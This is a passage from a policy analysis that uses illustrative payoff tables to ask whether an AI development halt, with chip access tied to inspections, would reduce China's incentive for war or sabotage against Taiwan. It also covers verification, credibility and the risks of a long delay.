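| China inside a halt it trusts | 100 | 40 | 5 | 10 | 125 |
| China outside a halt it trusts | 100 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 90 |
| China outside a halt it doubts | 100 | 5 | 5 | 60 | 40 |

War is a bad choice for China in every row, but it is much worse when China has joined a halt it trusts. A halt that China doubts leaves it in the same position as the race did, because it still can't buy chips and still thinks its rivals are advancing. If China joined but kept its doubts, the margin against war would be 75.

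China's leaders will usually trust only partly that their rivals have stopped. Let *q* be the probability they assign to their rivals having really stopped. Denying rivals chips is then worth 60 − 50*q*, and the margin is 40 + 50*q* if China is outside the halt and 75 + 50*q* if it is inside. If *q* is 0.5, the margins are 65 and 100. On these numbers, going from no trust to full trust adds 50 to the margin, and access to chips adds 35.

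### Which assumptions drive the result

The 60 matters most and is the hardest number to estimate. It is the harm China expects from American dominance, multiplied by the chance that an attack would prevent it. Here the harm is assumed to be 300 and the chance 20%. If China's leaders thought AI was merely a useful industry and put the harm at 50, denial would be worth only 10. The margin in a race would then be 90 even with China cut off, the same as when China stays outside a halt it trusts.

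So a Chinese government that doesn't expect decisive AI has little reason for a preventive attack, with or without a halt. This creates a problem for supporters of a halt, who have to convince Beijing that superintelligence is possible and extremely dangerous to win its agreement. If they succeed before China can check what American companies are doing, they could lower China's margin from 90 to 40 and make an attack more likely for a while. Stressing the danger of losing control over AI rather than the danger of American dominance wouldn't help, because China would want to stop an American project in either case.

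The model also leaves out the political value of unification. Valuing it at 50 would lower every margin by 50. War would then be worthwhile for China, by a margin of 10, only in the rows where it was cut off in a race or outside a halt it doubted. If unification were worth more than 125, China would attack in every case, regardless of AI. AI can therefore change China's decision only if the political case for war is strong but not overwhelming.

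China could also sabotage Taiwan's factories or power supply instead of going to war. Suppose it then lost 20 from retaliation, captured nothing, and stopped half as many chips as a war would. All the gains and losses from stopping chips would also be halved.

| Situation | Cost of sabotage | Lost access | Denial to rivals | Margin against sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, China cut off | 20 | 2.5 | 30 | −7.5 |
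| Race, China can buy chips | 20 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| China inside a halt it trusts | 20 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| China outside a halt it trusts | 20 | 2.5 | 5 | 17.5 |

On these numbers, China gains from sabotage if it is in an AI race and cut off from advanced chips, though war is still a bad choice. The race could therefore raise the risk of sabotage or a partial blockade well before it makes an invasion worthwhile.

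China could also put pressure on chipmakers without using force against Taiwan. It controls exports of rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need. In October 2026 the Taiwan Affairs Office denied reports that TSMC had asked suppliers to look for alternatives to mainland rare earths, and said the controls were meant to "regulate exports" rather than "prohibit exports", according to Global Times' *Chinese mainland spokesperson slams reports of TSMC asking suppliers to assess alternatives* (2026). Refusing export licences would be much cheaper than fighting, and China could reverse the decision.

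### What halt-conditioned supply would offer China

China can do little to earn better access to chips under existing American controls, but making supply conditional on a halt would give it a way to do so. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar bargain, called the Secure Chips Agreement. It concedes that Beijing might find the agreement antagonistic, but argues that controls China could loosen by giving verified assurances would be fairer than a complete cut-off.

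That comparison made the bargain look better in 2025. The United States has since made some NVIDIA chips available to China case by case, so Beijing may hope to buy chips without accepting a halt. China would gain more from joining if licences stayed rare, but until it joined, their rarity would also keep it in the most dangerous row of the table.

The offer includes more than chips. Scher and colleagues point out that a member state could make and own AI chips without fear that other states would take protective action against it. They suggest that non-members could also lose the right to rent chips in member states or to use AI models there over the internet. A Chinese government might see this as more of a threat than an offer.

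In return for access to Taiwan's chips, China would have to let inspectors into its chip factories and data centres, give up training larger models, and use the chips it bought only for permitted purposes. These are large concessions for access to a supplier that Beijing may soon forbid Chinese companies to use. If that access were worth 15 to China rather than 40, joining would add 10 to its margin rather than 35.

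Proof that American companies had stopped developing advanced AI could matter more to Beijing than Taiwan's chips. Scher and Thiergart imagine a case in which an American company builds AI that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war if development continues. The two governments then make a mostly one-sided agreement. China checks that American development is slow, while China itself faces less inspection because it has far fewer chips. China might also get the previous generation of AI models or a share of the economic gains.

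This is only a scenario, and it would be hard to get American policymakers to accept it. But it suggests that sales to China and inspections of Chinese sites need not come first. Inspections of American data centres would do more to reduce the preventive motive, which depends on what China believes American developers are doing.

### Whether China would believe the offer

China has reason to doubt that the United States would keep selling it chips. Washington loosened its chip controls in January 2026 and tightened them again in November. After that reversal, an American promise to sell chips for as long as China accepts inspections would look unreliable.

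The controls may also have made Chinese companies less willing to disclose what hardware they own. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Chinese announcements of new supercomputers in the late 2010s and early 2020s frequently led to American sanctions. In 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest computers. Under a halt, China would have to tell foreign inspectors where all its AI chips are, including smuggled ones. Few owners would do that if Washington could use their answers to punish them, so an amnesty for declared chips would probably be necessary.

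Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a moratorium would work. They argue that armed forces want exactly the capabilities it would forbid, and that without verification each side would assume the other was continuing in secret. Their objection is strong against a voluntary pause but weaker against the draft agreement, which includes inspections and penalties. Those inspections would still have to convince a Chinese government that expects to be deceived.

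The United States could also try to make its AI less frightening to China before reaching any agreement. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses ways for Washington to lower the risk of preventive war by showing that it would not use powerful AI to crush its adversaries. At some points in the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war. Restraint is harder to show with AI, partly because private companies build most of it and Beijing would have to trust them as well as the government.

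China would find promises about chips more credible if it risked little by relying on them. Members of the halt could deliver chips in regular batches as inspections on both sides proceeded, and agree that only a finding by inspectors could stop deliveries. China would still want to keep Huawei and SMIC in business as insurance, and the other members would have to accept that, provided inspectors could count the chips the two companies made.

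### The danger of a long delay

A halt might start years before China joins. The delay would be dangerous mainly if China was cut off and could not tell whether the United States had stopped. For example, suppose the chance of an attack was 2% a year in that situation and 0.5% a year if China trusted the halt. Over five years, the chance of at least one attack would be 9.6% in the first case and 2.5% in the second. (These rates are invented too.)

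Sarah Kreps, in a paper in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that much of the danger comes from a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other. She concludes that faster development could make the world more stable. Supporters of a halt would reject that conclusion, but a halt that left Beijing uncertain for years would carry the same danger.

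Deadlines could make the delay more dangerous. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, warns that further efforts to deter Beijing could make it feel it was losing its chance to use force. Announcing that chip sales to China would end on a certain date, or that the terms for joining would get worse each year, could have a similar effect. Keeping the terms open and unchanged would be safer, because China would lose little by waiting and would always have an alternative to force.

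Waiting for China before starting the halt would not avoid the problem, because American development would continue and Beijing might fear it more each year. Washington would do better to let Chinese inspectors check American data centres from the first day, even if China had not yet joined. It could also allow some chip sales to Chinese sites that had accepted inspectors. China might buy the chips and never join, so the first sales should be small.
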